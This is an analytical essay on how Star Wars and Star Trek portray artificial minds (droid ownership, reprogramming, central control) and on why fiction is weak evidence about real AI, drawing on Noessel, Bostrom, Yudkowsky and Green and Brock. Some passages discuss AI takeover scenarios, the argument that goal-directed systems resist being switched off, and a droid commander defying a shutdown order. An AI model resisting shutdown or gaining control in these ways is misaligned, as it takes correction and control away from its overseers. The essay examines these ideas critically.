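Most droids do one kind of work, and having no other purpose makes them easy to sacrifice. R2-D2 is an astromech, which the official entry *Astromech Droid* describes as a utility robot for maintaining and repairing starships. In *The Phantom Menace* (1999), an enemy fleet damages a queen's ship as it escapes, and a row of astromechs rolls out onto the hull to repair the shields. Enemy guns blast them off one after another, but none of them turns back, and R2-D2 finishes the repair alone.

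An owner can control a droid because its programming can be changed, but anyone else with access to that programming can give the droid another purpose. Looper's *Do The Droids In Star Wars Have Feelings?* recounts that Rebels reprogrammed K-2SO, an Imperial security droid. In *Rogue One* (2016), he walks through an Imperial base without arousing suspicion because he still looks like an Imperial droid. He dies holding off soldiers so that his new friends can steal the battle-station plans.

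IG-11 changes more slowly. He first appears in *The Mandalorian* (2019) as a hired killer who tries to shoot a child, but the title character, a bounty hunter, shoots him first. Kuiil, a farmer, finds the wreck and rebuilds him as a nurse. Even with new programming, IG-11 has to learn to walk and pick things up again, and Kuiil encourages him day after day. Kuiil believes that droids are neither good nor bad but reflect the people who shape them.

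At the end of the season, IG-11 walks into a group of enemy soldiers and blows himself up to save the child. The dialogue suggests that he has found a way to satisfy two sets of instructions. He asks the Mandalorian to confirm that the child will be safe with him, because only then can he fall back on his manufacturer's older command to self-destruct rather than be captured. Pop Culture Detective's video essay *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* describes this as overriding his programming, but it may be either free choice or very good obedience.

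### Armies with a single switch

The battle droids of *The Phantom Menace* have almost no minds of their own. Their owners, the merchants of the Trade Federation, control them through a computer on an orbiting ship, which is cheaper than giving each droid a proper brain and keeps them almost perfectly loyal. The official entry *Battle Droid* says they "weren't designed to be smart", since they were meant to win by numbers. They take over the peaceful planet of Naboo and put its people in camps.

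It also means that destroying one ship defeats the whole army. Anakin, aged nine, flies a damaged fighter into the control ship and sets off its reactor with torpedoes aimed at something else. The droids on the planet below stop in the middle of a battle they were winning.

The Separatists, who fight the Republic in the next war, therefore give some of their droids individual brains, as Archivum's *Central Control Computer* explains. The animated series *The Clone Wars* uses this for comedy. Ratcliffe's *7 times battle droids made us laugh out loud* recalls a droid who boasts that he and his comrades are independent thinkers, to which the comrades reply in unison, "Roger, roger."

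However independent the droids are, their owners can still switch them off. Darth Sidious, the future emperor, secretly controls both sides of the war. Once he has won it, he has Vader order the droids to shut down, and nearly all of them do. The Empire melts many of them down in plants like the one on Corellia, which the official entry *Droid decommissioning facility* describes. Central control prevents the droids from taking over, but it also helps Sidious seize the galaxy.

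Another official entry, *Super Tactical Droid*, tells how the droid commander Kalani blocked his army's shutdown. In *Star Wars Rebels*, set years later, he explains that he thought the order was an enemy trick. He and his remaining troops are on a remote planet, still fighting a war that everyone else has finished, and he captures the next visitors so he can stage its last battle. He doesn't try to conquer anything for himself. A machine that its owner can't stop may simply keep following its last orders, which would be dangerous if those orders were worse than Kalani's.

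### The charge of slavery

In *Star Wars* (1977), C-3PO, stranded in the desert, says that droids seem to be "made to suffer". Gibbons and colleagues argue that this is true in two senses, because people build droids to do dangerous work they would rather avoid and then treat them with contempt for being droids. The films repeatedly show scrapyards and workshops full of damaged, frightened machines, which Gibbons and colleagues compare to the laboratory in *Frankenstein*, where a man makes a living thing and then refuses to care for it.

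Pop Culture Detective argues that if one intelligent being owns another and has absolute power over it, that is slavery. This applies to droids only if they are the sort of being that can be enslaved, which a toaster is not, so the essay looks at how they behave. They show fear, guilt and grief, make jokes, form friendships, deceive people and react as if in pain. We could add that they have wishes about their own future. When Anakin, freed from slavery that day, leaves home in *The Phantom Menace*, he promises C-3PO that he will make sure his mother doesn't sell the droid, and C-3PO is appalled to learn that this is possible.

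The films treat human slavery as evil but the ownership of droids as normal. *The Plight of Star Wars' Droids* (2013), from the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, finds it most interesting that neither the heroes nor most of the audience are bothered by this. It compares droids to the house-elves in *Harry Potter*, magical servants whose treatment outrages one of the main characters, and most readers come to share her view. No human hero in the main Star Wars films takes up the droids' cause in that way.

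L3-37 argues for droid rights herself, and the film makes fun of her for it. When Lando asks if she needs anything, she answers "Equal rights?", and he rolls his eyes. She fights to free other droids, but when the crew need her star maps to escape from Kessel, they wire what is left of her mind into Lando's ship, the *Millennium Falcon*. Lando later loses the ship, and her with it, to another man at cards. Nobody on screen asks whether she would have agreed to this, though Lando grieves for her.

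Kee (2023), in *Resisting Their Programming*, a study of *The Clone Wars*, argues that a droid's protection depends on having a clearly distinguishable "human" identity. A human shape does little to help. The heroes cut down battle droids by the hundred, though these have arms, legs and heads, while people risk their lives for R2-D2, who looks nothing like a human. Kee finds the same division among the clones, human soldiers bred in bulk for the Republic, a few of whom gain a name and a story while the rest remain expendable. If she is right, sympathy in these stories depends more on how well known a character is than on its capacity to suffer.

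This complicates the idea that Star Wars shows people and machines getting on well. People and droids do coexist, at least when no emperor is in charge, but they could do so peacefully even if the droids had no say and were kept much like slaves.

Obi-Wan Kenobi seems to think droids would take over if their owners let them go. In *Attack of the Clones* (2002), he tells a friend who runs a diner that if droids could think, there would be none of us here. He assumes that thinking machines would get rid of people, and concludes that droids can't think because people are still around. R2-D2 is a problem for this argument, because he plans, lies and keeps secrets, mostly to rescue Kenobi's friends. If any of that counts as thinking, a droid can think without wanting to get rid of anybody.

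Most other unrestrained droids don't support Kenobi's claim either. C-3PO stays with Luke without a restraining bolt, and L3-37 wants freedom rather than power. EV-9D9, who runs the gangster Jabba the Hutt's droid workshop, enjoys torturing other droids, but she does it as part of her job for an owner. The closest thing to a machine uprising against everyone is in the comics, where a malevolent mind called the Scourge joins droids into a collective, as Looper's *Star Wars Needs To Address Its Biggest Droid Problem* (2026) recounts. In the films, bolts and memory wipes mainly stop droids from leaving, hiding and remembering, which is useful to owners but has little to do with keeping humanity safe.

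### What defenders of the heroes can say

One defence is that the droids belong to comedy and fairy tale, where servants grumble, panic and get hit on the head without anyone taking it seriously. Lucas modelled R2-D2 and C-3PO on two quarrelling peasants in Akira Kurosawa's film *The Hidden Fortress* (1958). On this view, a viewer who worries about C-3PO's working conditions may be misreading the genre. This explains why the question seldom comes up, but it doesn't show that the question is silly. *Harry Potter* is a fairy tale too, and J. K. Rowling raises the question there. Gibbons and colleagues suspect that the comedy dulls viewers' reactions, though they offer this as a question and don't test it on viewers.

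Affection is a better defence of droid ownership, but it protects a droid only as far as the owner's good nature and convenience allow. Luke tells C-3PO to drop the "sir", repairs him and leaves his restraining bolt off. In *Andor*, the old droid B2EMO is practically one of the family. Wallace's guide says that owners who spend a long time with their droids find them loyal friends. Looper replies that such people "are still their owners", and the films support this. In *Return of the Jedi*, for example, Luke sends both droids to Jabba as a gift. This is part of a rescue plan, but Luke hasn't told C-3PO, who learns from a recorded message that he has a new master. The Mandalorian hated droids until IG-11 gave his life for the child. Giant Freakin Robot's *Droids Are Slaves In Star Wars And It Needs To Be Addressed* complains that, in a later season, he makes a frightened astromech go into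 danger.

Some droids may be better described as employees. BB-8, an astromech in the more recent films, must obey his pilot. *Gendered AI*, from the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, still counts him as free-willed because he could rebel and quit. BB-8 does act like a loyal colleague, but none of the films shows an astromech resigning, so we don't know whether the pilot would let him leave or use a restraining bolt to keep him.

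Treating droids as property would be easy to defend if they felt nothing. Looper reports that Lucas did not consider them sentient, but argues that the stories have since moved beyond his view. Pop Culture Detective quotes Lucas as saying in 1977 that he set out to "make two robots, and make them into human beings". These statements are compatible, because a writer can give a machine a human manner for the audience's sake and still suppose that it feels nothing. But if droids feel nothing, C-3PO's terror is like the crying of a doll, and much of the plot becomes hard to follow. R2-D2's journey across the desert, for example, makes sense to viewers because they believe he cares about getting there.

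Droids also can't use the Force, which Kenobi describes as an energy field that all living things create. This may suggest that they aren't alive in the sense that matters, but it is a weak argument for owning them, because most people in the films can't use the Force either and aren't sold for that reason.

Droids need not all have the same moral status. *Of Battle Droids and Zillo Beasts* (2015), a chapter in a book on Star Wars and philosophy, uses the films to separate whether a being counts morally at all from how much it counts. A battle droid controlled from orbit may not count at all, in which case only the control ship has anything like a mind. C-3PO has a much stronger case because he has decades of memories and dreads losing them. If awareness grows with experience, as the background material says, regular memory wipes keep most droids below the level at which their owners would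 need to feel guilty. Whether this is a humane or a very sinister way to run a workforce of machines depends on how aware the droids already are when they are wiped.

### Ten thousand years without an upgrade

Hardly any droids in Star Wars improve themselves, but L3-37 began as an astromech like R2-D2 and rebuilt herself from spare parts. Pop Culture Detective calls this recursive self-improvement, a term for a machine improving its own ability to improve itself, so that each round of changes speeds up the next. L3-37 did improve herself, but *Solo* doesn't show her using her new abilities to design a still cleverer version of herself, and no other droid copies what she did.

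In *Attack of the Clones*, C-3PO enters a factory where machines build battle droids and calls it perverse. The machines only mass-produce a design that the factory's living owners have approved, and nobody in the film uses droids to invent better droids.

Technology as a whole barely advances. Wallace's guide says that droids have done the galaxy's unpleasant jobs for "uncountable generations". According to Wookieepedia's *War droid*, which also draws on games and other stories outside the films, battle droids are thousands of years older than the Republic. Kenobi tells Luke that the Jedi guarded that Republic for over a thousand generations, or more than 25,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Some new models do appear. Luke gets a poor price for his landspeeder in the 1977 film because a newer one has reduced demand, and the Separatists improve their battle droids during a single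 war. But R2-D2 serves from *The Phantom Menace* to *The Rise of Skywalker*, a span of more than sixty years in the story, and nobody replaces him with a far more intelligent droid.

People in this galaxy therefore never face a droid that is far beyond anything their ancestors dealt with. The same kind of restraining bolt works on droids from different generations, and society has had thousands of years to get used to both. People also don't make copies of the best droids. R2-D2's backup of C-3PO shows that a droid's memory can be copied, but no rebel thinks of making a thousand R2-D2s, even though R2-D2 has already won several battles.

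Droids are everywhere in Star Wars, and their owners make most decisions about them. Star Trek has fewer artificial persons, but its characters argue about them more.

| | Star Trek | Star Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The ship's computer is equipment. Data may refuse dismantling and the Doctor controls his novel, but neither ruling settles what they are. | Droids are property. Owners buy, sell and give them away, and no film shows a court hearing a droid's case. |
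| Means of control | Computers with little initiative, off switches, Starfleet orders and, for some years, a ban on synthetic life | Ownership, restraining bolts, memory wipes, built-in prohibitions, narrow designs and central control of armies |
| Number of minds | Usually one computer per ship and very few androids, but many holograms with the Doctor's program | Millions of separate droids, plus armies that may share one controlling computer |
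| Who decides | Captains and Starfleet, with an occasional tribunal | The owner, or anyone else who gets hold of the caller, the programming or the control signal |
| How failures end | The crew usually talks the machine down, outwits it or destroys it. The Borg and a few others return. | A runaway finds a new master, a rebel becomes part of a ship, and a defeated army goes to the furnace. |

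## What a plot requires, and why stories are weak evidence

The *Enterprise*'s computer seldom acts on its own, and droids in Star Wars have barely improved in thousands of years. The characters don't explain why, but the writers' needs largely do. The crew would have nothing to do in an episode if the computer could run the whole mission by itself, and Luke Skywalker would not decide a war if droids had kept getting smarter.

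In 1990 the physicist and novelist John Cramer listed several "basic incompatibilities between good story telling and accurate prophecy". The economist Robin Hanson quoted them in *Biases of Science Fiction* (2006), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Cramer wrote that a story needs conflict and suspense, which an overly powerful technology can spoil. The future has to look enough like the present for readers to understand it, so most authors extend existing trends and make few radical changes. They also have to follow a small group of characters, whereas most real revolutions involve thousands of key people. The characters can't be much more intelligent than their author.

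Cramer based his list on his own judgement and experience in the trade, but he offered no counts to support it. Hanson added only that he would love to see a more detailed analysis.

### Heroes who still matter

A machine far cleverer than any human is especially hard to write about. In *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on the blog Sci-fi Interfaces, the designer Christopher Noessel asks what plot is left if the machine can outthink everyone at every step. He finds that writers avoid the problem by limiting the machine. Skynet, the military computer in the Terminator films, isn't very clever. The defence computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is so new that it still has weaknesses people can exploit.

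Cramer's point about intelligence is slightly too strong. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend days on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes in seconds, and he could decide who the murderer was before he began. But Doyle only had to make Holmes look clever to readers. A writer would have to work out a superhuman machine's moves to show what it would really do, and extra time might not help with that.

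A small cast also leaves little room for a team of inventors. Data has one maker, Noonien Soong, and the M-5 has Richard Daystrom. The novelist L. R. Lam, interviewed for TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, says that stories often give an AI a single inventor, although real science is much more collaborative. A single inventor makes a machine's faults look like one man's faults. Daystrom's machine kills people because Daystrom is proud and desperate, so a viewer might conclude that the remedy is a better inventor. In a real company, the cause might be a deadline, a supplier or a test that nobody ran, all of which are harder to dramatize than a flawed inventor.

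### Machines that talk

Beth Singler, who studies AI and religion at the University of Zurich, says in the same TechRadar article that an AI in a story also has to communicate with the other characters, which "reflects and reinforces our existing bias towards communication as a sign of intelligence". Even R2-D2, who only beeps, has C-3PO to translate for him.

In fiction, viewers can usually infer a mind from fluent speech, because the writer has given the machine both. A viewer who hears C-3PO fretting about the future is right to conclude that, within the story, he has a mind and is worried. Outside fiction, a machine can produce fluent speech without having a mind. A program may write a confident, polished paragraph about a medicine and get the dose wrong. Lam worries that people will trust what these systems produce without checking it.

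The same requirement pushes silent machines out of the story. Software that sorts job applications or sets insurance prices may affect more lives than any android, but it has no lines, and a character can't easily argue with it. By Noessel's count in *Untold AI*, about 74% of the AIs in screen science fiction are robots. Robots that pass for human have become popular, and he suspects this is partly because a line of dialogue saying that a character is a robot costs less than prosthetics or computer graphics.

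Singler thinks people already treated conversation as a sign of intelligence, and that stories built on this habit. She does not blame science fiction when people believe a chatbot is somebody, any more than she blames existing religious ideas when people find God in one.

### Threats that people can beat

The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) analyzes the top 200 science fiction films and television shows of each decade since the 1950s. It begins with a typical 1950s story, in which a mysterious threat appears in a world much like the viewer's own. The heroes investigate it with science and technology, failure seems possible, and then they work out what to do. Heroes also defeat the M-5 and the droid control ship over Naboo in later stories, and a series can't easily continue if the threat wins.

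Machines also make convenient villains. Noessel notes in *Untold AI* that a film-maker who uses a wicked robot doesn't have to condemn any country or ideology, and the audience can hate the robot without guilt.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how such choices might affect people's judgement in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he argued, we will overrate the scenarios that make good stories, because writers choose them and they become more familiar. He called this *good-story bias*. He gave the example of humanity suddenly dying out, without warning and with nobody to take its place. This may be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off robot warriors, he wrote, but it would make a less entertaining film.

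Bostrom's remedy is to believe dull hypotheses somewhat more and dramatic ones somewhat less. He thought this would shift concern towards disasters that are hard to sell as stories, and might raise the overall estimated risk of disaster. The argument depends on a premise that Bostrom introduced with "suppose" and didn't test. He also gave no figure for the correction, which makes it easy to overdo. Pandemics make gripping films and also happen, so being dramatic doesn't count against a scenario. The correction should remove only the belief that came from seeing the scenario so often.

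Some dangers seem to go untold because they would make dull stories. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of advanced AI, says that some very dangerous kinds of misalignment would not make interesting films. One example might be a slow, nonviolent takeover in which people delegate one decision after another to AI. Each step might be a sensible purchase approved at a meeting, so it would be hard to identify a climax.

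Stories about peace also have to entertain. Noessel remarks that a world run by a kindly superintelligence may offer no story, because everything in it works. The same is true of a more modest success, in which inspectors find most faults early and engineers fix them before anybody gets hurt. This may be the most likely way for people and machines to live together safely, but few people would watch a weekly series about it. A peaceful series therefore needs machines with enough personality to be good company and enough faults to cause trouble that the crew can resolve by the end of each episode.

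Peaceful stories also leave out how people made the machines good, which is what a real society would most need to know. Noessel's example is the loyal astromech BB-8, because the films never show how anybody made him good. In *Untold AI*, Noessel calls how people get to a good machine "the interesting bit". Stories about wicked machines have the same gap, and many give no reason for the wickedness or a silly one. But the gap may do more harm in a peaceful story, where a viewer can come away thinking that machines are friendly unless somebody corrupts them.

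In the film *Chappie*, a robot learns on its own to value life. Noessel takes the lesson to be that people are so lovable that a machine will come to care about them whatever its starting point. He considers this the worst lesson in his survey, and also the most soothing. But he argues that a machine's makers would have to build in that care from the start.

### What 115 films and series teach

Noessel's larger aim was to find out which stories about AI people should be telling but aren't. He started with a workshop in Norway in autumn 2017, where he and seven others wrote down every AI from film and television they could think of on sticky notes and sorted them into themes. Afterwards he added titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. The list in Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* has 115 entries, including four from Star Trek and five from Star Wars.

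He asked what each title implied people should do about AI now and identified 35 "takeaways". One title could have several. The most common takeaway in *Untold AI* was that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the warning that evil people will use AI for evil, and then that AI will try to subjugate humanity.

Noessel then collected manifestos from groups of AI experts and reduced them to a single list of "imperatives", the things the experts said people must or should do. Finally, he matched the two lists. For example, he linked the lesson that AI will try to subjugate people to the imperatives that an AI's goals must align with ours and that it must not do what its makers don't want.

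In June 2018 he found 22 imperatives on screen and 27 missing. The missing ones rose to 29 when he added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped to write. The gaps are uneven:

| What the experts want | On screen | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The right kind of AI | 11, such as goals that align with ours and a way to unplug it | 7, such as reasons that people can understand and a right to human review |
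| A sound way of building it | 2, including study of how people react to AI | 7, such as research money, good design tools and a wider range of people in the room |
| A watch on AI systems in use | 1, a lookout for malicious AI | 1, better measures of what AI can do and of its effects |
| An accurate public picture | None | 4, such as less hype and better-informed legislators |

In a further group, on managing risks, stories deal with monopolies and autonomous weapons but not with jobs or legal liability.

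Noessel explains the second row by saying that building things is slow and repetitive, so films reduce it to a montage. He first wrote that he had no idea why monitoring was so rare, but later in the same post he suggested that a writer would have to explain both the AI and the monitor before anything happens.

*Untold AI* also lists eleven lessons that appear on screen but match none of the experts' concerns. Several come from friendly fictional worlds, such as the ideas that AIs will be ordinary citizens, want to become human and learn to value life. *Untold AI* set aside the question of whether an AI is a person because human-level AI seemed a long way off in 2018, but TechRadar now reports that people are debating whether chatbots are conscious.

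These counts are rough. Noessel did all the tagging himself and calls it "much more of a craft than a science". He counts security against intruders as missing, although *Rogue One* is on his list and its rebels reprogram an Imperial droid. He also counts the experts' call to build superintelligent systems that balance each other as missing, although one of his 35 lessons is that several AIs may keep each other in balance. The fourth row of the table inflates the total because it consists of advice on how to talk about AI, which Noessel admits is hard to turn into a plot.

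The survey also represents long series poorly. It counts *The Next Generation* as one entry, with the same weight as a single Avengers film. Noessel scored each title's attitude to AI from −2 to +2, and he gave the series +2 because of Data, disregarding Data's murderous brother. The average for all titles was slightly negative.

Even so, the contrast between the first two rows is too large for a few corrections to erase. Screen stories show a good deal about what a machine is like and very little about how people make and check it. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) reaches a related conclusion. It disputes the hopeful view that science fiction gives readers a space to examine the social and ethical effects of new AI, because the topics one would expect to be prominent in such fiction generally aren't.

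A plot that agrees with the experts isn't necessarily likely, either. Noessel also ranked the titles by how well they kept to the science, giving a point for each lesson that matched an imperative, taking away five for each myth and multiplying the result by the critics' rating. *The Terminator*, a film about a killer who travels through time, came in the top ten, partly because it teaches the sound lesson that its characters would have been safer with a way to shut Skynet off.

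### History from a planet that does not exist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, found that more than half of the people he tried to introduce to the subject brought up the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that this is a mistake even for people who know the stories are invented.

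People treat the Terminator films as if they were the history of a planet enough like Earth to offer lessons. When Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war. Hardly anyone takes the films as prophecy, and people who had watched them didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the day the machines in the series start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real.

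Yudkowsky's main complaint about stories is that they follow one line of events and give no probabilities. A forecaster can say that she doesn't know, or that three outcomes are about equally likely, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword into an alien ship with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black disc with 45%. Nobody could read a whole book of this, so authors settle every question, whether or not they have a reason for the answer.

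A short name then comes to stand for all of these answers. "The Matrix" stands for machines that rule the world, keep humans in capsules, feed them a simulated life and face an armed resistance. Each of these is a separate claim. Yudkowsky describes the difficulty in *bits*, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that cuts the possibilities in half. Ten bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024, and every further bit doubles that number. He estimates that a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might need about a hundred. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to single out this scenario from all the others. Anyone who opens the discussion by asking whether *The Matrix* will happen has skipped that work.

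A film can also set the terms of a debate. Somebody who starts from *The Matrix* thinks of two armies and asks who will win. This framing leaves out the many kinds of mind people might build, and how much could depend on what they do beforehand. Yudkowsky's other example is the pitiless Borg of Star Trek. When somebody mentions connecting brains to computers, people who have seen the Borg ask whether the future will contain them. It would be better to ask why such a connection should make anybody less kind.

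All of this applies equally to the friendly stories. If the example is Data instead of the Borg, people will ask whether an artificial mind would want to be human before anyone has given a reason why it would.

### Two calculations

The first calculation shows what bundled details do to a probability. Suppose somebody hopes for a future on the pattern of *The Next Generation*, and breaks it down into five claims. Powerful computers will wait for orders. Artificial persons will remain few. Those few will like human company. People will stay in command. Serious faults will show themselves while there is still time to correct them. Suppose also that each claim is 80% likely, which is generous, and that none of them depends on the others. The chance that all five come true is

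0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. Each part looked like a safe bet, but the whole is more likely to fail than to happen. With ten such details, the figure would be about 11%.

Real details do depend on one another. If computers wait for orders, people can stay in command more easily, so the true figure could be higher than 33%. It could never exceed 80%, because the whole story can't be more likely than any one of its parts. If the claims tended to make one another less likely, the figure could be much lower.

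This doesn't mean that peace has a 33% chance, because the probability of coexistence also includes the many ways people and machines might share a society that looks nothing like Star Trek. A low figure for one story, whether Star Trek's peace or Terminator's takeover, is not an argument for the opposite outcome.

The second calculation shows that a story about peaceful machines is no evidence of a peaceful future if it is equally likely to be written whether or not peace is coming. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. People and machines will eventually live in peace in 400 of them, so a person who knows nothing more should put the chance of peace at 40%. Now suppose that somebody writes a hit series about peaceful machines in half of the worlds of each kind. The series then exists in 200 worlds where peace will come and 300 where it won't. A viewer who finds the series on her television is in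 one of those 500 worlds, so she should still put the chance of peace at 200 out of 500, or 40%.

Authors may have some insight into whether peace is coming. Suppose they write the series in 60% of the worlds where it is and in 50% of the rest, so the series is 1.2 times as likely in a peaceful world. There are now 240 worlds with the series and peace, and 300 with the series and no peace. Given the series, the chance of peace is 240 out of 540, or about 44%. To justify raising the viewer's estimate from 40% to 90%, the series would have to be 13.5 times as likely in the peaceful worlds.

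The figure of 1.2 is invented, but the true one is probably close to 1, because studios want writers to give them lovable robots and beatable villains whatever real machines are going to be like. Noessel's survey on Sci-fi Interfaces offers a little support. In its count by year, the number of titles about AI didn't closely follow the "AI winters" of 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when research money dried up. The count doesn't cover the stories' content, but it does suggest that film-makers weren't responding to the state of AI research.

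Many peaceful stories together are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the stories aren't independent. Writers grow up on each other's work and sell to the same few studios, so twelve Star Trek series don't count as twelve independent pieces of evidence. If five stories were independent, and each was 1.2 times more likely in a peaceful world, together they would raise the probability of such a world from 40% to about 62%. Anyone who counts the peaceful stories this way would also have to count the frightening ones against them.

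### What a story can still do

Philosophers often use invented cases to test general principles. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, however unlikely it is to occur. For example, a viewer who accepts that nobody should own Data, as the series describes him, has to give up the principle that people may own whatever they build, or add an exception. She doesn't need to believe that anyone will ever build an android. The literary scholar Nina Beguš defends fiction on similar lines in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, saying it can be a "public space for experimentation and reflection" and doesn't have to mirror real technology.

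Yudkowsky himself thinks rejecting fiction entirely would go too far. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), he argues that abstract argument is, if anything, easier to abuse. It is easier to write the sentence "Slavery is good for the slave" than a believable story in which this is true, because a reader is more likely to notice gaps in the claim when she sees it played out.

Hanson (2009) was not persuaded by a piece of Yudkowsky's own fiction. He wrote that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can move them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He saw no reason to expect the beliefs an author steers readers towards to be better than any other author's, and he preferred explicit academic arguments.

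Hanson is right about the danger, but viewers can guard against some of it by changing details of the story. If a viewer would reach a different verdict about a grey cabinet that said the same things as Data, she has learned that his face influenced her judgment. She still won't know whether any real machine resembles Data, because an author can stipulate that an android has attachments, while an engineer would have to find out whether a real machine has them.

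A story may also illustrate an argument that somebody has already made without it. AISafety.info uses several stories this way. King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice get exactly what they ask for and fail to foresee the consequences, as Geordi La Forge does on the holodeck. The site reports that many people in the field dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*, because audiences see Skynet as malicious when the worry is about machines that don't care. But it also gives the case for the comparison. Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals, and it resists when they try to switch it off. Both behaviours follow from a general argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay running, since it can't achieve much once it's turned off.

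That argument would be just as strong, or as weak, if nobody had made the film. A practical way to check an illustration is to take the story away and see whether any argument is left. With Skynet there is one, and people can dispute it on its merits, but the claim that robots will come to love us because Chappie did has no support without the film.

Even acceptable illustrations have drawbacks. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay compares a film title to a compressed computer file, which saves hours of explanation but loses detail and adds noise. Another reader warns that a vivid example can make a danger seem more likely than the argument warrants. It can also have the opposite effect, because some audiences dismiss the whole argument as science fiction once they hear science fiction mentioned.

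The third defence is that science fiction stops people from assuming that the future will be like the present. Yudkowsky concedes this in the comments. He says that people who read none of it tend to picture today's world with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks added, and often end up "spontaneously reinventing really bad science fiction". Somebody who has read about many different futures at least knows that there are other possibilities.

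People who want to think about the distant future also have few alternatives to fiction. Hanson observes in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that academics hardly discuss it, because it is hard to say anything rigorous about it and they don't want to be mistaken for wishful thinkers. Most of the discussion therefore takes place in science fiction, where a community around the more realistic branch tries to make projections that fit the best available knowledge. The economist Simon Kuznets, as Robert Fogel recalls in a passage quoted by Econlib, said that science fiction writers had come closer to an accurate forecast than economists, who declared in 1850 and again at the end of the century that such rapid progress could not possibly continue.

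Kuznets's remark is a good warning against assuming that change is about to stop, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two stories that both contain a great deal of change, such as one in which machines serve people and one in which they replace them. Writers also make systematic errors. In *Pitfalls of Prophecy*, an essay for Locus Online, Westfahl (2009) describes one such error, the assumption that people will drop an old method as soon as a better one exists. In a 1925 novel by Hugo Gernsback, a machine that records thoughts has entirely replaced the pen, yet the hero still signs an autograph. Westfahl adds that science fiction writers repeatedly deny predicting anything and say they explore a variety of possible futures.

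This cure works only if the stories really differ. One item on Cramer's list gives reason to doubt that they do, since authors keep the future recognisable so as not to lose their readers. Star Trek's officers hold staff meetings, and people in Star Wars run farms and argue in bars, so a viewer who knows only these two has seen worlds that are still fairly close to the present. Wider reading would give her more possibilities to consider, but she would still need evidence from outside the stories to judge how likely each one is.

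Stories are useful for suggesting possibilities that people might otherwise miss. An engineer who watches William Riker walk up behind Data and switch him off might ask who can reach her own system's switch, and whether the system could prevent them. She will have to test the system to find the answer.

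## How watching a story changes what people expect

Watching Star Trek may change what people expect of real machines, even if they accept that the show is no evidence of what those machines are like. To test this, researchers need an experiment in which they randomly assign people to one story, another story or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the story. A survey of fans can't show that a story changed their expectations, because people who already like machines may choose to watch shows about them.

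Stories may change beliefs in at least four ways. A viewer may be too absorbed to argue with the story. Years of similar stories may alter her sense of what is normal. A vivid scene may come to mind when she judges a risk. And a fictional machine may give her a first idea of a kind of machine she has never encountered. All four can affect the same person, and experiments seldom fully separate them.

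### Too absorbed to argue

Psychologists call absorption in a story *transportation*. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe how a gripping story takes up a reader's attention, feelings and mental images, so that she loses touch with some of what she knows about the real world. In their account, she is afterwards fonder of the sympathetic characters and readier to believe what the story implies. They suggest three reasons: an absorbed reader rarely stops to object, vividly imagined events may affect her like real experience, and she may adopt the beliefs of characters she likes. Anything that breaks her concentration should weaken the effect.

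In one experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Although the account contains no argument that malls are dangerous or that hospitals should supervise patients more closely, the half who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more common than the other half did. They also favoured tighter limits on patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

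This comparison can't prove that absorption changed anyone's mind, since nobody assigned the students to be absorbed. People who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs didn't predict who became absorbed. In a further experiment, they asked 69 students to circle every passage that seemed false. The more absorbed students drew about four circles on average, compared with more than ten for the less absorbed.

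Only the fourth experiment, with 258 students, changed absorption directly. The story, "Two Were Left", is about a boy and his dog starving on an iceberg, and neither can bring himself to kill the other. Some students read it as they would for fun. Others had to look for words too hard for a fourth grader, which made them less absorbed. All then answered questions about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant closer agreement with the story. Students who looked for hard words averaged 4.65, and those who read as they would for fun averaged 4.86. Students who had read an unrelated story, or none, averaged 4.50.

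The gap of 0.21 between the two groups of readers is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In about 60% of random pairs with one student from each group, the ordinary reader would agree more with the story, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the gap may reflect how well the students understood the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for comprehension, the effect on beliefs remained reliable with one measure of it but not with the other.

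In Green and Brock's experiments, students who read "Murder at the Mall" became about equally absorbed, and their beliefs shifted about equally, whether they thought it came from a newspaper or a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, some of the 274 students believed they were reading a doctor's dream, and that made little difference either. Many students in these experiments forgot the label, so in the fourth one Green and Brock made everyone confirm it before starting. The result was the same. Knowing that a story is invented therefore does less to stop it from changing people's beliefs than they might suppose.

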